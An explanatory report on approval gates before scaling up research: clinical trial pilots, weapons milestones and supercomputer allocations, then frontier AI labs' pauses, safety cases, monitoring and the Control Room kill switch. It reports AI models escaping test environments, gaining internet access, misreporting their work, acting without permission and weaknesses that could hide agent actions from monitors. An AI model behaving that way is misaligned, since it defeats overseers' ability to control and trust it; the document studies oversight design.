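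The trial's managers then looked at two measures that were not in the criteria. Recruitment averaged 1.08 patients per hospital per month, or 1.83 among the seven hospitals that had recruited anyone. This was weak evidence, because leaving out hospitals with no patients would improve the average in any trial, although some of those hospitals had only just opened. The completeness of the main outcome data was more persuasive. Staff recorded the time a wound took to heal by weekly telephone call, and none of those data were missing, while the postal questionnaires covered secondary outcomes such as pain and quality of life. The red rating also rested on only 21 patients, eight of whom had not replied, so the true rate of non-response could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

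The steering and data monitoring committees raised no major concerns, and the funder approved the main phase. The investigators increased the number of hospitals from 20 to 29, required fewer patient visits, and later tried newsletters, free pens and reminder calls to get questionnaires back. The warnings still proved correct. Patients continued to return too few questionnaires, and the funder extended the trial by 20 months, partly because of slow recruitment and the COVID-19 pandemic, which halted recruitment for five months.

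The investigators nonetheless completed the trial and consider it a success. A program that applied the red line automatically would have ended the trial over a secondary questionnaire. But adding measures after seeing the results undermines the purpose of setting criteria in advance. One remedy is to write down beforehand which measures can stop the project by themselves and which can only lead to changes.

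### How often a missed target stops a trial

Of the 134 trials that Herbert and colleagues audited, 97 planned an internal pilot, and 87 of those stated their progression criteria. At the end of the period, the use of three-band criteria rose from 2 of 17 trials approved in 2015 to 16 of 26 approved in 2016. External pilots had a poorer record. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* cites a 2019 review in which fewer than a fifth of pilot protocols published between 2013 and 2017 reported clear criteria.

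The best source on what happened after the pilots is *A review of current practice in the design and assessment* (Rosala-Hallas, Gamble and colleagues, 2019), which examined the funder's monitoring files for 57 trials with internal pilots. No trial stopped at its gate; 56 continued, and the decision on the other was on hold. Of the 56 that continued, 33 had met their criteria and 14 had missed them, while the files did not make clear whether the remaining nine had met theirs.

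According to the files, the funder acted on ten of the 14 failures. Five trials had a second review with new targets, three had a recovery plan and three continued under close monitoring (one trial had both a second review and monitoring). The files recorded no action for the other four. Across the whole group, 14 trials changed the design of the main phase because of the pilot, mostly to make recruitment easier, for example by adding hospitals or admitting a wider range of patients.

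The sample may understate how often trials stop, because it covered trials that were still active or on their way to publication and may have missed some that closed early. Some trials do stop at the gate. The COMMANDO trial, which tested a computerised scale that helps obese children to eat more slowly, ended after its pilot missed every criterion. In *Control, Fludrocortisone or Midodrine for the treatment of Orthostatic Hypotension (CONFORM-OH)*, Mossop, Al-Ashmori and colleagues (2025) report a pilot that needed 64 patients in ten months and had set its red line at 40, or 0.5 per site per month. It recruited 13, or 0.25 per site per month, largely because many of the patients screened were already taking one of the drugs and because the pandemic had drawn staff away. The steering committee recommended closing the trial a month before the pilot was due to end.

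Near misses are a harder test of a gate than these clear failures. The Sheffield "booster" trial, which tried to keep middle-aged people physically active, missed several of its pilot criteria, including a requirement that 75% of participants supply three-month measurements. The main phase went ahead with changes, but the trial later closed early because it had too few participants and too little usable data, a problem the pilot had already identified.

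Rosala-Hallas and colleagues find the high continuation rate reassuring. Investigators choose an internal pilot when they are fairly sure the trial will work, and a standalone feasibility study when they are not. In an earlier group of 89 standalone studies, 20 came out as not feasible. Another possible explanation is that people are reluctant to end a project they have already funded and staffed, a tendency psychologists have tested in experiments. The review can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not follow the 14 trials to see whether they reached their targets. An older audit cited by Herbert and colleagues found that only 85 of 151 trials funded by the programme reached their planned size, but it did not report separately on those that had missed a pilot target.

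A reviewer who never refuses a project has a catch rate of zero, so by the formula in the previous section, stopping bad trials could not justify this gate. Any value it has comes from the amendments and from the pressure that a known review date puts on investigators. The gate is also hard for outsiders to check. Rosala-Hallas and colleagues found the criteria in the latest protocol, the trial's public plan, for only 36 of the 57 trials, although all but one had criteria somewhere in their records.

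### Space missions and weapons programmes

NASA's closest equivalent to a gate between pilot and full scale is Key Decision Point C, where a mission moves from design and technology development to construction. After an independent board reviews the project, the Decision Authority approves a budget and a schedule, and NASA measures later overruns against them. The US Department of Defense has a similar series of milestones for weapons.

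The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants officials at such points to check whether the critical technologies have been shown to work and whether the design is stable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technologies could help the Pentagon deliver faster. It covers 104 of the costliest programmes, in which the Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). The average time from starting a programme to delivering a capability has risen to over 12 years, which the Army Times headline wrongly describes as the delay.

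These programmes still run late despite decades of formal milestones. GAO's auditors found programmes that had postponed interim milestones while leaving their delivery dates unchanged, or that had not set new dates. A gate gives little warning of trouble if managers can postpone it without revising the rest of the plan. Officials have also often let programmes through without the knowledge GAO asks for. In the 2020 assessment, according to HSToday's *DOD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster Increases Importance of Program Knowledge*, the largest programmes were still going ahead "with limited knowledge", although growth in their costs and schedules had generally levelled off.

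The natural test of GAO's advice is to compare the overruns of programmes that had the required knowledge at each decision point with those of programmes that did not. Smaller overruns in the first group would be consistent with the advice but would not prove that the knowledge requirement caused the difference. A programme that modestly updates an existing ship will have mature technology at its gate, and it would probably have stayed near its budget without any gate. A capable programme office is likely to test its technology early and to control its costs. Some overruns also have little to do with knowledge. In its previous assessment, for example, GAO named inflation as one reason for cost growth.

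Programmes that pass their gate later can also show smaller overruns simply because auditors measure overruns against the budget approved at the gate. Suppose two identical programmes are each expected to cost $1 billion at first and $1.4 billion after two years of testing, and each ends up costing $1.5 billion. If one passes its gate before the testing and the other after it, the first overruns by 50% and the second by 7%, although they cost the same. The later gate does give the approver a more accurate estimate, which is useful because the approver might refuse at $1.4 billion. Finding out whether it also lowers the final cost would require comparing total costs in programmes of similar difficulty, ideally where a change of rules rather than a manager's choice decided which ones had to wait.

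The US Department of Energy funds AI-assisted research in stages through its Genesis Mission. In October 2026 it announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million to scale up projects that had already shown promise. This brought the programme's first-year total to 297 projects, 14 of them in the second phase, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. But first-phase grants run for nine months and most date from July, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, so those grants could not have finished by October. The winners' evidence must have come mainly from earlier work. The two phases provided different levels of funding, but in this first round the small grants did not serve as a pilot for the large ones.

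### Supercomputer time, in rising steps

Supercomputing centres come closest to having a gate between pilot and full-scale AI-assisted research, because they approve computing time. They measure it in node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. Each node on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has four graphics processors.

ACCESS, the programme through which US researchers share university supercomputers, gives them credits to exchange for time on particular machines. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists thresholds of 400,000 credits for the Explore level, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. The level above these, Maximize, requires a full proposal and is not awarded in credits. The centres that run the machines set their own exchange rates and can decline a project, so a researcher with credits still needs a centre's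 consent.

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, has more access steps. The sizes below come from ENCCS, a Swedish centre that helps researchers use these machines, and the times come from *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| EuroHPC tier | Node-hours on ordinary processors | Decision |
|---|---|---|
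| Benchmark | 7,000 | within 3 weeks of applying |
| Development | 20,000 | within 3 weeks of applying |
| Regular | 156,000 | within 4 months of the deadline |
| Extreme Scale | 625,000 | within 6 months of the deadline |

On nodes with graphics processors, the first three tiers are 1,000, 3,000 and 15,600 node-hours. Awards vary, and IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) lists only 200 to 2,500 node-hours for the two preparatory tiers. Each step in the table is between three and eight times the one before, so nobody has to judge a ninetyfold increase at once. Researchers can skip a tier, but EuroHPC JU intends the Benchmark tier for tests whose results go into a later Regular or Extreme Scale application. It handles requests for small amounts in order of arrival. For Regular awards, according to EuroHPC JU, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the competing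 proposals.

INCITE, a US Department of Energy program, allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and on Aurora, which is at Argonne National Laboratory. Its awards usually range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine. The 200,000 GPU-hour study of training documents in the first section would need about 50,000 node-hours on Frontier, so INCITE would probably reject it as too small.

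An applicant normally begins with a small award from the centre's director, who controls up to 10% of the centre's computing time and accepts requests all year. The team uses this award to adapt its program and measure how well it runs. Proposals for the large awards are due in June. Three outside scientists review the importance of the research in each proposal, and at least one specialist from each centre judges whether the team is ready to use the machine. Under INCITE's policies (INCITE, 2024), no team wins an award on technical readiness alone, and a promising team that isn't ready may get another small award instead. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers chooses the winners at the end of October, and the work starts in January.

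The readiness review depends on two kinds of scaling measurements. Strong scaling is the gain in speed when more nodes share the same problem. If a calculation takes 100 hours on one node and two hours on 64, it runs 50 times faster on 64 times the hardware, an efficiency of 78%. Weak scaling is how well the speed holds up when the problem grows along with the number of nodes. In its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, INCITE asks for data from the program the team will use, run on problems like those it will study. This stops a team from presenting good figures for an easier calculation.

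Reviewers can also use the measurements to check the number of hours the team has requested. Fifty runs of 12 hours on 1,000 nodes need 600,000 node-hours. If the team assumed 80% efficiency in that estimate but the tests show 60%, the same work needs 800,000. INCITE has applicants list the node-hours for each milestone, so reviewers can see what each part of the request is for and cut one part without guessing how the cut affects the rest.

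For 2026, INCITE accepted 75 of 143 proposals (52%) after a four-month review (INCITE, 2025). For 2023, it accepted 56 of 97 (58%), according to Newswise's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects*. In the past, only a quarter to a third of new applicants have succeeded. The overall rates are probably higher because they include teams renewing multi-year awards. Those teams must reapply every year, and INCITE has refused some of them, often because they had changed the project's scope or made too little progress.

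INCITE refuses far more often than the funder of the British trials. Much of the difference arises because INCITE's committee divides a fixed number of computing hours among rival proposals, so approving one means rejecting another. A trial's funder considers a single project that is already under way and has no competitors. The difference in refusal rates doesn't measure the quality of the decisions, since INCITE would have to reject some proposals even if all of them were good.

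An award of computing time is also a limit. When a project has used its hours, its ordinary jobs stop, and it has to apply again. Unused time normally expires with the award, after a year for most large awards and after three months for a EuroHPC benchmark. Trial investigators and weapons programmes can overspend and explain themselves afterwards, whereas a scheduler checks the balance before each job. Some centres are less strict. At another Argonne facility, LCRC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations* directs users who have used up their allocation to a backfill queue, which runs jobs when machines would otherwise be idle. On two of its machines, those jobs may last up to 12 hours. This is a sensible way for people to use idle chips, but a research agent that resubmits a job every 12 hours could go on working indefinitely after its approval had run out. A limit meant for agents therefore has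 to cover the backfill queue.

### What carries over to AI-assisted research

Much of this applies to AI-assisted research with little change. A team about to scale up an AI experiment can test the actual program at increasing sizes and assign GPU-hours to each milestone, as INCITE's applicants do. It can use the amber band from clinical trials, with the permitted changes written down in advance. It can also run the pilot on a representative mix of tasks, not only those its agents already handle well, just as a trial should include hospitals that are new to research. Refusing renewal when a project's scope has changed, as INCITE does, would also help with agents that drift from the approved question.

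The competition between proposals is harder to reproduce. A manager who reviews pilots one at a time, as they finish, is in the same position as the trial funder and may find a reason to continue nearly all of them. Reviewing several together, with a fixed pool of GPU-hours to divide among them, would restore the competition, but the pilots that finished first would have to wait for the rest.

The greatest difference between these gates and one for AI-assisted research is how long the review takes relative to the pilot. The wound trial's review ended about two months after its six-month pilot, adding a third to the time. A pilot of 300 GPU-hours takes three hours on 100 chips, so a one-day review would take eight times as long as the pilot, and INCITE's four-month review nearly a thousand times as long. Even the three weeks EuroHPC takes for its smallest awards would be too slow for a team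 whose agents finish several pilots a day. The practice worth copying is to grant small amounts quickly and reserve the expert panel for large requests.

The ceiling also matters more when a project can grow quickly. Investigators can't greatly increase the rate at which patients arrive at hospitals, so a clinical trial that continues after a doubtful pilot grows slowly, and its committees have months to notice the problem. A project run by agents can grow a hundredfold between two weekly meetings, so it needs a quota as well as a committee.

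AI-assisted research is in one respect easier to govern than clinical trials, because its pilots can be repeated quickly. When a trial's pilot misses its targets, repeating it takes another half-year of salaries and another group of patients, so reviewers have a strong reason to let the trial continue on a promise to improve. An AI team can fix the problem and run the pilot again by the next day. Its reviewer therefore has much less reason to approve a pilot that missed a criterion, as long as the team reports how many times it has tried.

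## How AI companies decide whether a larger run may start

AI companies first tied their checks to the amount of computing used in training. In December 2023 OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The draft required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, adjusted upwards for methods that get more out of each chip. Staff would fine-tune the model to bring out these abilities, test it with and without safeguards, and apply restrictions according to the scores. Anthropic's policy of the same year set the interval at a fourfold increase.

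A hundredfold increase in compute would trigger seven rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and four under Anthropic's. Smaller steps between tests make it less likely that a new ability will go unnoticed. In-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, emerged over roughly a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every doubling would fall inside that range two or three times, and tests at every fourfold step once or twice. But the doubling rule only set when tests happened. If the scores stayed low, a company could go through all seven doublings without anyone approving the next one.

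OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, so only this threshold affects whether training may continue.

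A model's capability is closer to what the company is worried about than the amount of computing a run uses, but it is harder to use when deciding whether a run may start. A manager can work out the computing in advance, but finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires testing a model that already exists.

### A large run held back for smaller ones

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the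 workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor every run that used tools. The July incident happened during testing, so a gate that applied only to large training runs would not have covered it. Exempting small projects from review makes sense when the only loss is wasted computing, but it is unsafe when a small project gives a capable model access to tools.

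On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident, might have Critical hacking abilities. The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence, but because it could not rule the abilities out, it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The company put the burden of proof on the model, as the IDAIS signatories wanted, but judged the proof itself.

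On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two further halts. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended and accept human oversight.

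The second of these halts is the clearest public example of a gate between pilot and full scale at an AI company, since OpenAI held back a large run while it gathered evidence from small ones. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the large run or what results would allow it to start. Its researchers may have written down such criteria privately, but without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether the company will apply a standard it set in August or choose one that fits the results.

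Small runs are also weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 training episodes (attempts at a task). A small run of 10,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, but a run of a million episodes would produce about ten cases. If the small run shows none, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 cases in the large run. Testers can make rare behaviour common enough to see by building situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but they then have to judge how closely those situations resemble the real run.

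OpenAI combined smaller runs with monitoring that continues after approval. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

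OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as generating the model output it checks. A project that spends 200,000 GPU-hours generating model output would need about 40,000 more for the monitors. Whoever approves the project should include those hours in its compute limit. Otherwise the team will have to cut either the research or the monitoring.

### The September pause and the restart

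OpenAI's second pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* both give that date, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably through a missing digit. The later date is almost certainly right, because training resumed on 1 October and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

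The monitoring system detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes and a person began to review it soon afterwards, according to Diario TI. But the run did not halt automatically as OpenAI had intended, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI had published a month earlier, teams had 30 minutes to explain a top-priority alert or pause the run. If this alert had top priority, staff took about five times that long. OpenAI has decided not to resume training that model, which makes it one of the few runs a company has publicly ended for good over safety.

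Before restarting the rest, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and set teams of its own agents to attack the new defences. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company found no path to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence for a restart because deliberate attacks test a safeguard harder than ordinary use does. The strength of that evidence depends on how able and persistent the attackers were, and OpenAI supplied both the attackers and the defences.

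METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI safety, had also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems after a trial review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

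Reports of the restart describe frontier training in general and don't mention the large run that OpenAI held back in August, so it is unclear whether that run has started. If it has, the public does not know what the smaller runs showed or who judged them sufficient.

Late in September OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI still hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. A company may therefore keep training a model it has refused to release, and that training needs its own approval.

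### Safety cases, stage reviews and Control Room

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

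For the technical part of the documentation, the team reviews its training tasks, data and earlier runs, and checks for grading flaws that would reward the wrong behaviour. It measures alignment with standard tests and worst-case stress tests, and watches for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. It also avoids training the model on its own written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable could learn to leave out the parts that monitors need to see.

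The operational requirements deal with who decides and what happens afterwards. Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research responsible for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take both into account. The guidelines also call for:

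- recorded dissent, including "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why
- audits, and openness about the run within the company
- the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model
- an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time
- a way to trace where else the company has used a model's output, such as in training data or grading, in case the model turns out to be misaligned
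- an account of the risks that remain

OpenAI has begun to use these procedures and expects to revise them. Clymer and colleagues had left open the question of what makes human approval meaningful. The procedures answer part of it by having named officers read a written argument and letting any of them refuse approval.

Giving three reviewers a veto, like requiring two signatures, helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer catches half of the unsafe runs and refuses a tenth of the safe ones, three reviewers whose errors are independent stop 87.5% of the unsafe runs and 27% of the safe ones. The reviewers in OpenAI's scheme are less independent, because they read the same safety case and one of them is responsible for the run. Staff who are free to record dissent could add some independent judgment.

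OpenAI has placed its safety work inside its research organisation. Mark Chen of OpenAI argues that this involves safety staff in decisions from the start, when previously they were a final check before launch. Critics cited by The Next Web say a safety team that reports within research is less independent. Both effects are plausible. Early involvement helps safety staff understand a run and change its design, but a veto works best when the person holding it has no stake in the run going ahead.

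A safety case covers only risk, so someone has to judge separately whether the run is worth its cost. Cooper's gates include this judgment as the question of value.

On 18 November OpenAI described a second set of gates, which controls where a model may be used. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move. In the research stage the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. As the model gains access to real systems, safety depends more on its alignment. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording leaves open when either has to be involved.

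These stage reviews would not by themselves prevent a project from growing, because a team could run a hundred times more training without leaving the research stage. The safety case for the run is the approval that applies to such growth, and OpenAI has started to enforce it automatically.

The company introduced the enforcement system, called Control Room, on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job sends its number with each request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling its number, after which the model produces nothing more for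 it. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds and doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers constantly change and which may contain errors. The job's program may keep running after the cancellation, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it can't get more work from the model.

Control Room shortens only the last part of the delay, because the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Under the August procedure, an alert may take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so a suspicious job could run for about an hour. On 1,000 GPUs, that is about 1,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the size of the pilot in the worked example. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many alarms were false. If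 many alarms are false, staff may be slow to act on a real one.

Like a quota, Control Room enforces sign-off through the machines, because work without an approved case gets no model output. As Raj describes it, the system checks whether a job is authorised, but not how much it has used or whether it still addresses the approved question. A company that wanted to enforce everything an approval covers could attach a limit on hours and an expiry date to each case number. A person or a monitor would still have to judge whether the work had moved away from the approved question.

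### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In August, Anthropic held that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told TechCrunch it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

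A delay before pretraining is a good time for a review because the company has not yet committed the computing power, whereas OpenAI's September pause interrupted work already in progress. Six weeks is at least three times as long as either of OpenAI's pauses, but a delay's length is a poorer measure of care than what the company examined during it and what result would have made it wait longer.

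Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Testers can complete many short tests in that time because they can run thousands of copies of the model at once, but they can't test a task that takes the model three days or see how it behaves once hundreds of people have given it work that no tester thought of. Some of the model's problems were discovered only during later use.

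OpenAI had the same experience with a model trained to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole courses of action as well as single steps. It then restored limited access. Both cases suggest that a short review should lead to a small pilot release within the company, followed by a gate with a set date for a second decision.

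Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. The company prepares a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research and development, since such models can be dangerous before any customer uses them. But the requirement applies to the use of a finished model, so a larger training run could begin without a safety case.

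### What the law requires

The main laws in force on frontier AI don't require official approval before a larger run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will reach 10^25 operations. This notification can come before the run starts, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

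Under the Californian law, if a developer's published framework commits it to pause at some threshold, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for ignoring that commitment. The developer can change the framework without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The revision could make the commitments stricter or looser.

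OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. Its risk process covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight, so it may not cover a large experiment on an unreleased model.

Some officials want to go further. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now arise earlier, during development itself, but it wants to help set best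 practice, not impose requirements.

OpenAI has proposed a gate for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

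This would bring back something like the doubling rule of 2023, but based on the result of training instead of the amount of computing. The advantage of perplexity for a gate is that it follows directly from the average error that scaling laws predict, so a company could estimate before a run whether the model would cross the next limit and hold the review in time. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A long reinforcement-learning run could therefore make a model much more capable without triggering a review. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

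### Whether a company can judge itself

The companies' best evidence that self-approval works is that it has led them to spend money and to delay or stop their own work. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements were very expensive and delayed its frontier research. It has paused training twice, abandoned one model's training and withheld another model from release. Judged by how often they stop work, its reviewers are stricter than the funder of British clinical trials, which stopped none of the 57 trials that Rosala-Hallas and colleagues examined. Company staff also know the systems best and can decide within hours, while an outside panel like INCITE's takes months.

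These costs show that OpenAI sometimes stops, but not that it stops at the right times. Two of its halts came after models had already got out of their test or training environments. The restrictions on Astra and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence that review works, because in both cases OpenAI acted on test results before the model caused any known harm. Nobody outside the company can count the runs that its leaders approved but should have refused.

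Competition is a reason to expect companies to approve too many projects. A company in a close race will count the customers and the lead it could lose as part of G, its loss from wrongly refusing a good project. If that doubles G in the worked example from $125,000 to $250,000, the reviewer must catch about 64% of bad projects, up from 36%, for the review to break even. If the company also leaves harm to other people out of L, review will look even less worthwhile.

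The companies largely accept this point. OpenAI complains that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards, and Altman has asked Congress whether a joint slowdown would break antitrust law. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. He also observed that the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position, and suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next large models. When OpenAI first slowed its work on Astra, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the pause would survive commercial pressure. Parts of the pause lasted at least until 18 August, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a few weeks.

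The other main complaint is secrecy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and contrasts this with the Pentagon, which stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI argued that decisions about the future of AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine.

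In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess models during training and internal use, as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

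OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when these limits weaken its conclusions. The public therefore gets a second opinion on some of the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to start a larger run.

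## Experiments on how well people judge research proposals

Whoever approves a larger run, whether a company's leaders or an outside panel, has to be able to tell which projects are worth scaling up. In the worked project, a reviewer does more good than harm only if they refuse bad projects at nearly three times the rate at which they refuse good ones. Most experiments on this ability test whether experts who read the same proposals prefer the same ones. If two experts disagree about which of two projects is better, at least one is wrong, so low agreement means that a typical reviewer makes many mistakes. High agreement wouldn't show that reviewers judge well, because they could all be making the same mistakes.

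### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, ran such a test on proposals for AI safety research. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals, starting from 93 projects that researchers had pitched for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Each original project could spend up to $15,000 a month on computing, or $60,000 over the four months, not far below the $75,000 for the main phase of the worked project. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements before revising their scores.

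When one researcher working alone preferred the first of two proposals, another shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. In 19 of those 65, or about one in twenty of all comparisons, that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, and agreement reached 83%.

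Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals, some of this clear kind and others addressing different questions. Each pair was labelled with one researcher's preference, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. Often no second researcher had read both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the first one's discussion and checked whether the preferred proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These figures apply to proposals that someone already found easy to tell apart. Reviewers at a gate have to judge every proposal they receive, so the 53% is the better guide to their judgments.

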